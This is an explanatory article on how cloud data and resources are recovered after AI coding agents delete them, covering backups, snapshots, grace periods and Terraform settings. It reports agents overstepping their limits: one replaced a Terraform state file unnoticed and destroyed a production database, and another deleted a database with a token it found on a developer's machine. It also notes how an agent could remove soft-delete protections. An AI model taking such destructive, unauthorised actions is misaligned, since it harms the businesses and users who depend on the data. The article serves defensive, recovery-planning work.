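# Recovering cloud resources and data after an AI agent deletes them

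## What deletion means in a cloud account

A cloud provider rents out computing resources such as virtual machines, databases, disks (often called volumes), file storage and the networks that connect them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest providers, and many smaller companies offer simpler platforms. A customer's resources are held in an account, and the customer can create or delete nearly anything in it by sending the provider a short request over the internet. Normally, no employee of the provider looks at the request.

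An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs commands to complete an assigned task. Developers use agents to write and deploy software, which often requires access to the cloud account. Since 2025, several agents with such access have deleted production databases, the live databases that a business and its customers depend on. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reviews three of these incidents. In each, the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and a layer that the agent could not reach saved the data. Whether the data can be recovered depends mostly on conditions in the cloud: which copies existed, which of them the deletion also removed, and who could restore one.

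### How an agent comes to issue a delete

To delete a resource, an agent needs a credential, a secret such as an access key or token that identifies the account behind a request. Agents usually get one from a developer, who tends to have cloud credentials stored on a laptop or in a project's configuration files, where an agent running on the same machine can often read them. The agent then sends its request through the provider's command-line tool or directly to the provider's API (application programming interface), which accepts instructions from software.

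The provider checks the credential and what it permits, but not whether the deletion is a good idea. AWS denies every request by default and carries one out only if the account's policies allow every part of it and none explicitly forbids it. The root user, the account's master login, is generally an exception. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that at Railway, a hosting company, an operation runs when an authenticated caller requests it. Automated deployment scripts rely on this behavior. It also allowed an agent to delete the production database of the company PocketOS using only a token it had found on a developer's machine.

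Some agents reach the cloud through an MCP server, a connector built to the Model Context Protocol, which is a standard for giving language models access to outside tools. The connector does not in itself limit what an agent can do. One that AWS runs uses the operator's own credentials, so the agent needs the same permissions as it would for a direct call. However, AWS's managed MCP servers mark each request they pass on, and an administrator can write a policy that refuses deletions with that mark. Requests that an agent makes by running the command-line tool do not pass through those servers, so they are not marked.

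One command can also delete many resources at once. Tools such as Terraform create, change or destroy cloud resources based on files that describe them, an approach called infrastructure as code. Terraform records the real resources it manages in a state file, and its destroy command removes everything listed there. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how an agent deleted the whole DataTalks.Club course platform with this command.

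### Control plane and data plane

The control plane is the provider's interface for creating, changing and deleting resources such as databases, disks and projects. The data plane is the interface through which programs read and write the contents of a resource, for example by sending SQL statements to a database. Creating a storage bucket (a top-level folder for files) is a control-plane action, while putting a file into it is a data-plane action. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* explains that on Azure, control-plane requests go to one central address, while data-plane requests go to the individual resource's own address and may need a different login.

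A control-plane deletion removes the database server, the disk or the whole project, along with its contents. A data-plane deletion removes tables, rows or files, but the server keeps running and answering queries. Operators tend to notice a control-plane deletion quickly because applications lose their connection. Missing rows that are rarely read can go unnoticed for days, and by then the copies needed to restore them may have expired.

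Protections usually cover only one plane. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* says that the locks administrators put on resources apply only to control-plane operations. A read-only lock on a SQL database server prevents anyone from deleting the server, but users can still create, change and delete the data in it. Azure file shares can be deleted through either plane, so a lock on the storage account blocks a control-plane request to delete a share, but a data-plane request to delete the same share succeeds.

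A database login without the right to drop tables stops an agent from dropping them through SQL, but it doesn't stop the agent from deleting the server if it also holds a cloud key that allows this. Kaya and colleagues place all three of the incidents they review outside the database engine, in deployment tools, infrastructure as code and a volume API, where database permissions do not apply.

### What "deleted" covers

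Data usually stays in storage for some time after a deletion request. Google Cloud (2024) describes a deletion process that runs in stages and can take about six months. The company aims to mark data for deletion within 24 hours, and a recovery period of up to 30 days may follow. Removal from active systems generally takes about two months from the request, because for most services the storage software only marks the space as free and overwrites it later. Backups expire on a separate schedule, within 180 days.

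For an operator who wants the data back, there are four states to tell apart.

In the best case, deleted data is hidden but the customer can still restore it. Providers call this soft delete, and the time the customer has to reverse the deletion is the grace period. Google Cloud turns soft delete on by default for the storage buckets that support it, with a grace period of seven days, during which nobody can permanently delete the hidden files. Whether there is a grace period can depend on how the customer's data was deleted. Before the change announced in Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a volume deleted in the company's web dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, while one deleted through the API was removed immediately.

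The next category is data that only the provider can restore, from a provider-held copy that the cloud company keeps for its own purposes and the customer can neither see nor restore alone. AWS found such a copy for DataTalks.Club, but these copies are a poor basis for a recovery plan. Google Cloud keeps its internal backups to recover its own systems after a catastrophe, and stores customers' data there inside large aggregate snapshots. It promises to delete the data within 180 days but doesn't promise to keep it that long. It may also destroy the encryption key earlier, which makes the backup permanently unreadable.

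Some deleted resources and data have no surviving copy but can be rebuilt from other records. Networks and load balancers (which spread traffic across servers) are fairly easy to recreate if they are defined in code. Stored data is harder to rebuild; for example, a shop might reconstruct its orders from the payment company's records and confirmation emails, but the work would be slow and the result incomplete.

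Otherwise the data is gone, because the provider has overwritten the storage or destroyed the only key.

The provider's web console does not reliably show which state a deleted resource is in. Abdelwahab acknowledges that the deletion in the PocketOS case made backups look unavailable, although Railway later recovered the database.

### Five mechanisms

An operator can set up five kinds of protection in advance:

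- A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database as it stood at one moment.
- Point-in-time recovery restores a database to a chosen moment by loading an earlier full copy and replaying the log of later changes.
- Soft delete marks a resource as deleted while keeping its data for a fixed period in which the customer can undo the deletion.
- Object versioning keeps earlier versions of each stored file when somebody overwrites or deletes it.
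- Deletion protection is a setting that makes the provider refuse to delete a resource until someone switches the setting off.

No single mechanism covers every kind of damage, as Microsoft explains for Azure's file storage, where a storage account holds containers and each container holds files. The table below lists the Azure version of each mechanism and the kinds of damage it covers.

| Mechanism on Azure | Account deleted | Container deleted | File deleted | File overwritten |
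|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock on the account (deletion protection) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Container soft delete | No | Yes | No | No |
| File soft delete | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Versioning | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Point-in-time restore | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Snapshot of a file | No | No | No | Yes |

Deleting a file on Azure also deletes its snapshots (last row), so snapshots help only against overwriting. As the basic setup, Microsoft recommends combining a lock on the account, soft delete for containers, and versioning for the files. Switching these on is free, but the retained data adds to the storage bill.

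### Five questions that decide recovery

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for undoing an agent's action exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. Most production deletions fail the third requirement because customers will have seen error pages, which restoring a backup can't undo. The first two apply well to cloud data, but they need to be broken down further, because a copy that exists one day can be unusable the next for several different reasons.

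1. Does a copy exist? Redundancy does not count. Providers hold several live replicas of the same data to survive hardware failures, and Google Cloud notes that an action on the data may be replicated across data centres simultaneously. A deletion is an action like any other.

2. Does it predate the damage? A nightly backup taken after an agent has emptied a table is a faithful copy of an empty table. This matters most for data-plane deletions, where the database carries on working and the backup schedule carries on with it.

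3. Did it survive the delete call? Many deletions are cascading deletes, which also remove dependent items such as the backups attached to a database. The safest answer is an independent copy, meaning a backup that the credentials able to delete the original cannot delete.

4. Who has the authority to restore it? It may be the developer on duty, an administrator who is asleep, or only the provider's support staff. The answer affects how long the outage lasts, and sometimes whether the data returns at all.

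5. Is there still time? Grace periods run from hours to weeks, and an operator can cut one short by accident. A deleted Azure storage account may be recoverable for 14 days, according to Microsoft, but only if nobody has since created a new account with the same name. Someone who rebuilds in a hurry under the old name closes off the recovery.

A "no" to any of the first three questions, or to the fifth, rules out only that copy, so the questions are worth asking about each copy separately.

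### Recovery point and recovery time

Even a successful recovery usually involves some data loss or downtime. The recovery point is the latest moment before the damage to which the operator can restore the data, and writes after it are lost. The recovery time is the time from the damage until the service works again.

Both terms come from contingency planning, where they are normally targets. NIST's *RPO*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the recovery point objective as the point to which data "must be recovered" after an outage. The recovery time objective, in the contingency planning guide that NIST wrote for federal agencies, is the longest a system resource can stay unavailable before the effects become unacceptable. An organisation can write down any target it likes. What an incident reveals is the actual figure, and two formulas give it:

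data lost = writes between the recovery point and the deletion

downtime = detection + locating a copy + restoring + reconnecting

Suppose a shop receives 40 orders an hour and takes a snapshot of its database at 2 a.m. every night. An agent deletes the database at 5 p.m. If the snapshot survives, the recovery point is 2 a.m. and the shop loses 15 hours of writes, or 600 orders. If the staff need 15 minutes to notice, 45 minutes to find the snapshot, two hours to restore it and half an hour to point the applications at the new server, downtime is three and a half hours. Point-in-time recovery would reduce the loss, perhaps to a few minutes of orders, but do little to shorten the downtime. Having a restored copy ready would cut the downtime, but the 600 orders would still be missing unless the copy was more recent than the snapshot.

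Losing data can also lengthen the recovery, because data may have to be reprocessed after a restore. NIST points out that planners have to allow time for this within the longest outage they can tolerate. In the shop's case, someone has to re-enter or write off those 600 orders after the website is back.

The first formula also assumes that writing stops at the deletion, as it does when the whole server disappears. After a data-plane deletion, customers may keep placing orders for hours in a database that has lost one table. If the operator then restores the entire database over the live one, those later orders are lost too. Waghmare and Sufi saw this on a small scale with text files, where restoring a saved copy brought back the starting contents exactly but erased legitimate edits made in the meantime. An operator can avoid this by restoring to a separate server and copying only the missing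 table across, though recovery takes longer.

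## Restoring a deleted database from snapshots and logs

With a managed database, the provider runs the server for the customer. In Amazon RDS, the AWS service for PostgreSQL, MySQL and several other database engines, each server is called an instance. When an agent deletes an instance, its disk is deleted too, so the instance can't be restarted. The customer has to create a new one from a backup, either by restoring a snapshot or through point-in-time recovery, which also restores most of the changes made after the snapshot.

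### Loading a snapshot

The customer picks a snapshot in the provider's console, and the provider creates a new server from it. The new server has its own address, so someone has to point the applications at it before the service works again.

Taking snapshots more often reduces the number of lost writes. Each snapshot can be fairly small because it needs to store only what has changed since the previous one. Railway charges customers only for the data unique to each snapshot, as it explains in *Back Up and Restore Postgres*. But even with hourly snapshots, up to an hour of orders or messages could be lost, and recovering them requires a record of every change.

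### Replaying the log

Databases already keep such a record. Before PostgreSQL (or Postgres for short) alters a table, it writes the change to a log, so that it can sort out half-finished work after a crash. Point-in-time recovery puts this log to a second use:

1. The provider makes a full copy of the database at regular intervals, often nightly.
2. Between full copies, it sends the log to separate storage. RDS does this every five minutes, according to AWS's *Restoring a DB instance to a specified time for Amazon RDS*.
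3. After the damage, the customer chooses a moment to return to.
4. The provider creates a new server and loads the last full copy made before that moment.
5. The new server replays the logged changes in their original order and stops at the chosen moment.
6. The customer checks the data and points the applications at the new server.

If an agent has deleted the whole server, the customer restores to the last moment in the log, which RDS lists as the "latest restorable time". If the agent dropped a table and the server kept running, the log includes the drop, and replaying all of it would drop the table again. For a table dropped at 14:32, the customer has to stop the replay at 14:31.

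Logs can only be replayed forwards, so the provider needs a full copy older than the moment the customer wants to restore. Switching on point-in-time recovery after an accident therefore won't help. Railway warns that its restore window starts with the first full copy made after the customer enables the feature.

To restore a database on RDS, the customer opens "Automated backups" in the console, selects the database, chooses "Restore to point in time", picks a time and enters a name for the new instance. RDS leaves the original instance unchanged if it still exists. Railway also leaves the original unchanged and creates a second Postgres service.

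The new server will differ from the old one in some ways. RDS gives it the default groups of database settings unless the customer specifies others, and its disk can't be smaller than the original's. A restored Railway service runs without point-in-time recovery until someone enables it again.

This method depends on an unbroken log. On RDS, putting a Microsoft SQL Server database into single-user mode stops the latest restorable time from advancing for the entire instance. An operator can catch this by periodically checking that time with the `describe-db-instances` command. AWS warns that RDS does not detect the log gap when a SQL Server database uses bulk-logged recovery, and a restore may then fail. Even when the latest restorable time is recent, an operator can confirm that the backup works only by running a test restore.

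### 21 hours or five minutes

Suppose a provider takes a snapshot at 02:00 every night, and an agent deletes the database at 23:00. With the snapshot alone:

writes lost = 23:00 − 02:00 = 21 hours

If the provider also ships the log every five minutes, the last upload happened at 22:55 or later:

writes lost ≤ 5 minutes

That is about 250 times less. The deletion in this example comes near the end of the backup cycle, which exaggerates the log's advantage, but the average case is similar. If deletions fall evenly across the day, restoring from a nightly snapshot loses 12 hours of writes on average, while restoring with the log loses two and a half minutes.

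Recovery takes somewhat longer than restoring the snapshot alone, because the new server must load the same full copy and then replay up to a day of changes. More frequent full copies leave fewer changes to replay. Railway makes a full copy every week and a smaller copy of only the changes every day.

Both calculations assume that the backups still exist at 23:01. On RDS, deleting a database with the default options also deletes the nightly snapshots and the log, in which case neither figure applies.

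### Which backups outlive the server

RDS has two kinds of backup that customers tend to call "snapshots". It makes automated backups on its own, each consisting of a nightly snapshot plus the log. It takes a manual snapshot only when a person or script requests one. When someone deletes the instance, RDS keeps the manual snapshots but, by default, removes the automated backups. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, the reference page for the deletion request, describes the removal as immediate.

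Amazon RDS turns on automated backups by default, according to AWS's *Backing up and restoring your Amazon RDS DB instance*. AWS's *Backup retention period* lists a default retention of seven days for a database created in the web console, but only one day for a database created through the API or command line. The customer can choose a period of up to 35 days, and setting it to 0 turns automated backups off.

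Whoever sends the deletion request makes two choices about backups.

Since November 2018, AWS has let customers keep the automated backups of a deleted RDS database (*Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion*, 2018). The customer can then restore the database to any moment within the retention period, up to the last log upload. However, RDS makes no new snapshots after the deletion, and the old ones expire on their usual schedule. The customer has about a week to act with seven-day retention, but with the one-day default, the backups may be gone before anyone notices the deletion, particularly over a weekend.

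Customers can also have RDS take a final snapshot just before it deletes an instance. If the agent deletes a whole server, this is the best copy available, because it contains nearly everything up to the end and doesn't expire, while point-in-time recovery could lose the last five minutes. The final snapshot is much less useful if the agent emptied the tables before deleting the server, since it would contain the empty tables. In *Retaining automated backups*, AWS recommends taking a final snapshot even when the customer keeps the automated backups, because those eventually expire. Having both also covers the case where the agent emptied the tables first.

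When deleting a database, RDS takes a final snapshot unless the request explicitly skips it. A request that neither names the snapshot nor skips it is invalid, and the sender can fix the request in a few seconds by adding a name or the skip option. AWS's sample request uses the skip option.

Two other copies can survive an RDS deletion. If the customer has set RDS to copy automated backups to another AWS region, those copies remain even if the deletion request also removes the originals. The database may also have a read replica, a second server that continuously copies the first and shares the load of queries. If the replica is in the same region, RDS turns it into an independent database when someone deletes the original. Because the replica is already running, it could put the service back online faster than any restore. Like any replica, though, it protects only against deletion of the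 server.

AWS gives two different answers on whether its staff can recover anything after the automated backups are gone. The reference page for the deletion request says they can't, but AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* advises customers to contact support immediately after an accidental deletion because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". Since AWS doesn't promise recovery, it is safer to plan as if it were impossible. After an accident, though, contacting support is well worth trying, and the DataTalks.Club case shows that recovery can succeed.

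Railway offers backups of the storage volume, point-in-time recovery and a method for making dumps, which are database export files that any Postgres server can load. The customer has to switch on or set up each of them. Railway says that only dumps stored offsite survive the deletion of a project or volume.

Railway's instructions for making those dumps have the customer create a storage bucket in the same project as the database and upload a dump there every night. Dumps that need to survive deletion of the project should instead go to a store outside Railway, an alternative that Railway mentions. An agent with a Railway token then can't reach the copies, unless the login for the outside store is also kept in the project.

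| Backup | On by default? | How long it lasts | After deletion of the server or project | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDS automated backups | Yes | 1 to 35 days | Gone, unless the request keeps them | The customer beforehand; possibly AWS support for six days afterwards |
| RDS retained automated backups | No; may add to the storage bill | Up to the retention period | Still there | The customer |
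| RDS final snapshot | Yes, unless the request skips it | No expiry | Still there | The customer |
| RDS manual snapshot | No, the customer takes it | Until someone deletes it | Still there | The customer |
| Railway volume backups | No; storage costs extra | 6 days to 3 months | Gone | The customer, within the same project |
| Railway point-in-time recovery | No; storage and traffic cost extra | About 4 weeks | Gone | The customer |
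| Postgres dump | No, the customer makes it | As long as the customer keeps the file | Still there if stored elsewhere | Anyone with the file and a Postgres server |

Keeping RDS backups after a deletion costs little. AWS charges only for backup storage that exceeds the total disk space of the customer's running databases. In its example, a customer with 100 GB of running database disk, 50 GB of manual snapshots and 75 GB of retained backups pays for 25 GB. A customer whose only database was deleted has no such allowance, but a few days of storage still costs little compared with losing the data.

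It is less clear how long backups last after a deletion in Cloud SQL, Google's managed database service. In *Recovering Cloud SQL Database Deleted 9 Days Ago with 7-Day Backup Retention*, a customer posting as xingl724 asked whether anything was left two days after the backups should have expired. A forum reply, which is not a commitment from Google, said that automated backups typically disappear one by one after a deletion, starting with the oldest, and that Google had not documented any further grace period. If so, Cloud SQL customers have several days to act, whereas RDS by default allows none.

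An operator who is unsure how a service handles deletion can test it with a small database on the same plan and with the same settings as the real one. After the first backup, the operator deletes the test database the way an agent would and checks which recovery options remain in the console.

### Terraform's settings for the last backup

When Terraform destroys an RDS database, it fills in the two choices on the deletion request from the database's configuration. Somebody may have written that configuration years earlier, with no thought of an accident. OpenFabr's *Resource*, a copy of the documentation for Terraform's AWS plug-in, gives these defaults:

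| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `backup_retention_period` | 0 | RDS makes no automated backups |
| `delete_automated_backups` | true | Any automated backups go with the database |
| `skip_final_snapshot` | false | RDS takes a final snapshot before deletion |
| `final_snapshot_identifier` | none | The name of the final snapshot, required unless the configuration skips it |

Deletion protection is also off by default in Terraform, while the AWS console turns it on for new databases. Of the settings in the table, only the third has a default that protects the customer's data, and published examples override it. The basic example in the same documentation sets `skip_final_snapshot` to true. So does HashiCorp's *Manage AWS RDS instances*, a tutorial from Terraform's maker. This is sensible in a tutorial, because the reader destroys the database at the end and wouldn't want to pay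 for a leftover snapshot, but it is a bad setting for production. A database built from the tutorial's first configuration would have no automated backups and no final snapshot, so after a destroy command it could be restored only if someone had taken a manual snapshot.

The tutorial later adds a read replica, but this may not help with recovery, because the destroy command in the last step lists the replica among the 15 resources to remove. RDS would have turned the replica into an independent database if someone had deleted only the original, but Terraform deletes everything in its state file.

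A safer configuration has four lines:

```
backup_retention_period   = 7
delete_automated_backups  = false
skip_final_snapshot       = false
final_snapshot_identifier = "courses-final"
```

GitLab's engineers proposed the second line in *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, for a hosted version of their product, so that they could recover if Terraform accidentally deleted a database. They pointed out that it makes no difference to anyone who hasn't set up automated backups. The first two lines therefore belong together, since a retention period of 0 leaves no backups to keep.

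The second line may not always work. In a post on HashiCorp's forum, *Issue*, a user describes setting it to false and still losing the automated backups when Terraform deleted and recreated a database. One possible cause is that Terraform takes these values from its state file when it destroys something, so an edit to the configuration has no effect until someone applies it, but the post lacks the detail to confirm this. This uncertainty is another reason to rely on more than one kind of backup and to test the setting on a database that doesn't matter.

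Terraform can also delete a database without anyone running the destroy command, because some configuration changes make it replace the database with a new one. The UK Ministry of Justice's *RDS Data Loss Recovery*, a set of instructions for its cloud staff, covers the removal of the line that names the snapshot from which a database was originally restored. This change makes Terraform replace the database with a blank one. The instructions begin with connecting to the database to confirm that the data is gone. The ministry says the data is recoverable as long as `skip_final_snapshot` was not true.

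The two deletion settings apply only to deletions made through Terraform. An agent that calls the RDS API directly or uses the AWS command-line tool can skip the final snapshot and discard the automated backups, whatever the Terraform files contain. Manual snapshots and copies in another region would survive that call, though the same credentials might allow the agent to delete them with a separate call.

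### The DataTalks.Club deletion

DataTalks.Club is an online community that runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform stored two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries in an RDS database. On the evening of February 26, 2026, DataTalks.Club founder Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a different site, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS through Terraform.

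Grigorev decided to add the new site to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform, so that the two could share a private network. Claude Code advised against it. Grigorev estimated that sharing the network would have saved $5 to $10 a month, but using one project meant that the same commands could affect both sites.

Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and planned to create everything from scratch. He later recalled in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that the plan was to create about a hundred resources, when he had expected five or six. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission requests, so it began creating them before he could react, and he stopped it partway through.

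That left a set of duplicates next to the production infrastructure. Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates with the AWS command-line tool and delete only those. While it worked, he fetched the Terraform folder from his old computer and told the agent about it, so that it could compare the duplicates with the originals. The agent unpacked the archive and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system.

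The agent then had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates one at a time. It proposed `terraform destroy`, arguing that Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly. That would have been roughly true with the state file from an hour earlier, but the old file was in place, so the command deleted the course platform's database, private network, application servers and load balancers at about 11 p.m.

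Fortune (2026) identified the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That explains how the command reached production, but a confirmation step would probably not have prevented it. Terraform normally shows how many resources it will destroy, warns that this can't be undone and waits for someone to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline mentions an automatic approval option, which skips that question. But when a reader asked whether a check before deletions would have helped, Grigorev replied that the same thing would most likely have happened. He had seen the destroy command and had no objection to it, because he didn't know that the state file had changed.

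He was calm at first because RDS took a snapshot every night at 2 a.m., but the console showed no snapshots. The event log recorded that morning's backup, but clicking the entry did not bring it up. He had not known until then that deleting an RDS database also deletes its automated backups.

Around midnight he upgraded to a paid support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and AWS replied within 40 minutes. It confirmed that the request was to delete the database and all of the snapshots. It had also found a snapshot on its side that he couldn't see in his console. A phone call of up to an hour didn't recover the snapshot, and the support engineer passed the case to an internal team.

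While waiting, Grigorev rebuilt the network and servers from the Terraform files, which went fairly quickly. He also began to plan for never getting the data back. He thought he could find some way to continue the data engineering course then in progress, but the records of older courses would have been lost for good.

AWS restored the snapshot to Grigorev's account at about 10 p.m. on Friday, roughly 24 hours after the deletion. He created a new database from it and found 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers, and the platform came back online. According to the AI-generated summary in *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, Grigorev lost two and a half years of data. He did lose access to it for a day, but he recovered the old records, according to the first-hand account.

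Grigorev spent most of that day waiting for AWS. The safeguards he added afterwards include a nightly job that creates a new database from the latest automated backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. So if the snapshot had stayed in his console, he could probably have had the data back before 1 a.m.

Grigorev has not published the Terraform settings for the database, but we can infer most of them from what happened. He had nightly backups, so the retention period was above Terraform's default of 0. The backups vanished with the database, which fits the default for `delete_automated_backups`. The deletion succeeded without a final snapshot, so the configuration must have skipped it. A reader commenting on his post recommended changing these two deletion settings.

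Other readers disagreed about whether point-in-time recovery would have helped, which depends on whether the automated backups were retained. If they were, a customer can restore a deleted RDS database to almost any moment before the deletion, as the reader who claimed that point-in-time recovery survives a destroy command assumed. Terraform deletes these backups by default, which leaves nothing to restore from and supports another reader's objection that nobody can restore a database that no longer exists.

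The difference could have mattered to students, because the deletion came about 21 hours after the last nightly snapshot, on a weekday, with a course in its final modules. Grigorev doesn't say, in his post or in the Rootly interview, what happened to work submitted in those hours. He told Rootly that everything was back to normal, and wrote that all of the homework assignments were visible, but the latest answers to them could still have been missing. The row count doesn't settle this, because he gives no count from before the deletion. Both accounts describe AWS bringing back a snapshot, and neither mentions replaying a log. If the snapshot was the one from 2 a.m. and nobody replayed the log, any answers submitted on Thursday between then and 11 p.m. were lost, unless students resubmitted them.

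## Undoing the deletion of volumes and projects within a grace period

Grigorev had to wait a day for a snapshot because RDS gives customers no way to undelete a database. Many other cloud services apply soft delete to whole disks or projects, which lets the operator reverse a deletion within a grace period. The same disk or project then comes back with everything written to it before the deletion, and nobody has to load a copy or replay a log. However, the grace period can run out before anyone notices the deletion, and some deletions have no grace period.

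### How the timer works

On Google Cloud, a project is the container that holds the resources of one application. Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* describes what happens when someone deletes one:

1. The request changes the project's status from `ACTIVE` to `DELETE_REQUESTED`. The project stops working immediately, and Google disconnects it from the account that pays its bills.
2. A 30-day timer starts. Google emails the person who made the request and any technical contacts that the customer has registered.
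3. During those 30 days, a project owner can restore the project with one command.
4. When the timer runs out, Google purges the project, meaning that it permanently deletes the project and everything in it.

Applications fail at step 1 just as they would after a permanent deletion, so an operator facing a sudden outage should check for a pending deletion before restoring a backup. Restoring a backup would take longer and lose the most recent writes.

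The provider still has to store the data during the grace period, and the customer often pays for it. AWS charges the normal rate for a deleted disk until the grace period ends. Deleted resources can also count towards the customer's storage limit, which can stop the customer from rebuilding a service during that time. In the support thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on Railway's free plan couldn't redeploy a service because the old volume was still taking up space.

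### Grace periods and undo steps

| Resource | Grace period | On by default? | How to undo the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS disk | 1 to 7 days | No, it needs a retention rule | Select the disk in the Recycle Bin console and choose "Recover" |
| AWS disk snapshot or machine image | 1 to 365 days | No, it needs a retention rule | Restore it from the Recycle Bin |
| Google Cloud project | 30 days | Yes | Open "Resources pending deletion" and choose "Restore" |
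| Azure backup | 14 days, extendable to 180 | Yes | Choose "Undelete", then "Resume backup" |
| Azure backup vault | 14 days, extendable to 180 | Yes | Open "Manage Deleted Vaults", choose "Undelete Vault", then undelete the backups inside |
| Railway volume | 48 hours | Yes | Follow the link that Railway emails at the time of deletion |
| Railway project | 48 hours | Yes | Restore it from the bottom of the project selector, or follow the emailed link |

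AWS's Recycle Bin originally covered only disk snapshots and machine images, which are templates for starting virtual machines. A customer who deleted a disk had to restore it from its last snapshot. In November 2025, AWS extended Recycle Bin to the disks themselves, which it calls EBS volumes (*Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes*, 2025). A recovered disk keeps its permissions and encryption status, and it can run at full speed immediately, without waiting for data to download from a snapshot.

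The customer has to create a retention rule in every AWS region where there is something to protect. AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?* distinguishes rules that cover all disks in a region, apart from any the customer excludes, from rules that cover only disks with a particular tag. The region-wide kind is safer, because a tag rule misses every disk that someone forgot to tag, including disks that an agent created. To bring a disk back from the command line, the operator needs its ID:

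```
aws ec2 restore-volume-from-recycle-bin --volume-id vol-01234567890abcdef
```

Recycle Bin wouldn't have helped DataTalks.Club because it doesn't support RDS databases. AWS's *Recover deleted EBS volumes, EBS snapshots, and EBS-backed AMIs with Recycle Bin* lists only the three resource types in its title. Recycle Bin does help customers who run their own database on a virtual machine, even if the agent deletes both the machine and its disk.

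The command `gcloud projects undelete PROJECT_ID` restores a deleted Google Cloud project, but someone has to reconnect the project to a billing account by hand, which may not work for the first few hours. Some services take up to 36 hours to recover, and the settings that let users log in through Google can take one to three days.

Stored files may not last the full 30 days. With the default soft delete on a storage bucket, they can disappear after seven days, and without soft delete they may be deleted immediately. An operator who restores a project on the tenth day could therefore find the servers intact but the files missing.

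Azure Backup applies soft delete to backups and to the vaults that contain them. If an agent deletes a virtual machine and its backups, the operator must undelete the backups and then restore the machine from one of them, so any writes since the last backup are lost. Microsoft doesn't charge for keeping the deleted backups for the first 14 days. It sends a warning on the 12th day and deletes the backups on the 15th.

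After an undelete, new backups don't start until someone chooses "Resume backup", as Microsoft's *Configure and manage soft delete in Azure Backup* explains. A restored vault also lacks its private network connections and the identities it used to reach other resources. An operator who forgets these steps could leave the machine without new backups.

Railway customers usually restore a deleted volume through a link that Railway emails them. In *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), a customer who had deleted a production volume a few minutes earlier asked for a snapshot, and Railway's support bot replied that the link was already in the account's inbox. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data* (2026), a Railway employee told gcerdas16 that deleted projects also appear at the bottom of the project selector for 48 hours. It is safer if more than one person can read the inbox that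 receives these emails.

### How a deletion can escape the timer

On AWS, the usual problem is a missing Recycle Bin rule. AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin* warns that a resource matching no rule is deleted permanently, and that the first rule for a resource type in a region may not take effect immediately. Creating a rule after a deletion doesn't bring the resource back. AWS also says its support staff can't recover a deleted machine image for a customer who has no backups. Customers can easily test the setup by creating a small disk, deleting it and checking that it appears in the bin.

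An agent with broad permissions could delete the Recycle Bin rule that protects a disk, then delete the disk. AWS's *Amazon EBS launches Rule Lock for Recycle Bin to prevent unintended changes* (2022) announces a lock that stops people from changing or deleting a region-wide rule by accident.

Alarms can also come too late. AWS sends its `deleteVolume` event only when a volume is permanently deleted from the Recycle Bin, not when it enters. An operator who relies on that event will learn of the deletion only after it can no longer be undone, so it's better to check the bin on a schedule.

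Some services let customers permanently delete a resource before its grace period ends. AWS doesn't allow this in Recycle Bin, where a deleted disk stays until someone restores it or the grace period ends. Railway's dashboard doesn't seem to allow it either. When the user ddsna wanted to free up space, there was a button to restore a deleted volume but none to remove it immediately.

Azure Key Vault stores encryption keys and passwords, and losing a key can make intact data unreadable. The service has a purge command, which the customer can block by switching on purge protection. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* says that nobody, including Microsoft, can then override the protection.

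Azure backups are at risk if someone switches off soft delete before deleting them. This requires the Backup Contributor role, according to Microsoft's *Soft delete for Azure Backup*, a page for Azure's cloud in China. Microsoft now prevents this in five regions for Recovery Services vaults, one of its two vault types. In other regions the block is still in preview, and it applies only to recent software versions. Version 2.75.0 of Azure's command-line tool cannot switch off soft delete, but earlier versions can, and can then delete the backups immediately. An agent using an older version could therefore bypass the protection.

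Until late April 2026, whether a deletion at Railway had a grace period depended on how the customer requested it. On April 13, a customer trying to fix a conflict between two volumes deleted the wrong one through the API and lost the production data. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether Railway had even a low-level snapshot, and an employee replied that API deletions had no grace period.

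A project's grace period doesn't necessarily protect the resources in it. Google Cloud's *Shut down and restore a project with Oracle resources* warns that customers can't recover Oracle resources they delete before deleting the project. This matters because agents often delete resources one by one. Terraform's destroy command does the same, and the project's 30-day grace period never starts unless the project itself is in the state file.

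A Railway customer who had accidentally deleted a Postgres service restored their website by creating a new service and attaching the old volume to it. But the volume was still due for deletion on August 12. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume* (egartei5), the support bot explained that the emailed link would cancel the deletion. If the deletion had not been cancelled, the database could have disappeared again after the problem seemed to be fixed.

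Some providers offer no grace period at all. Akamai's *Delete a volume* states that deleting a volume "cannot be undone".

### Wiping a volume

Deleting a volume removes it from the project and starts the grace period. Wiping a volume erases its data but leaves the volume in place, so there is no deleted resource to restore.

Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume also deletes all of its backups. Wiping may now be more dangerous than deleting, because Railway has announced its 48-hour undo only for deletions. After a wipe, the dashboard would still show a healthy volume attached to the service.

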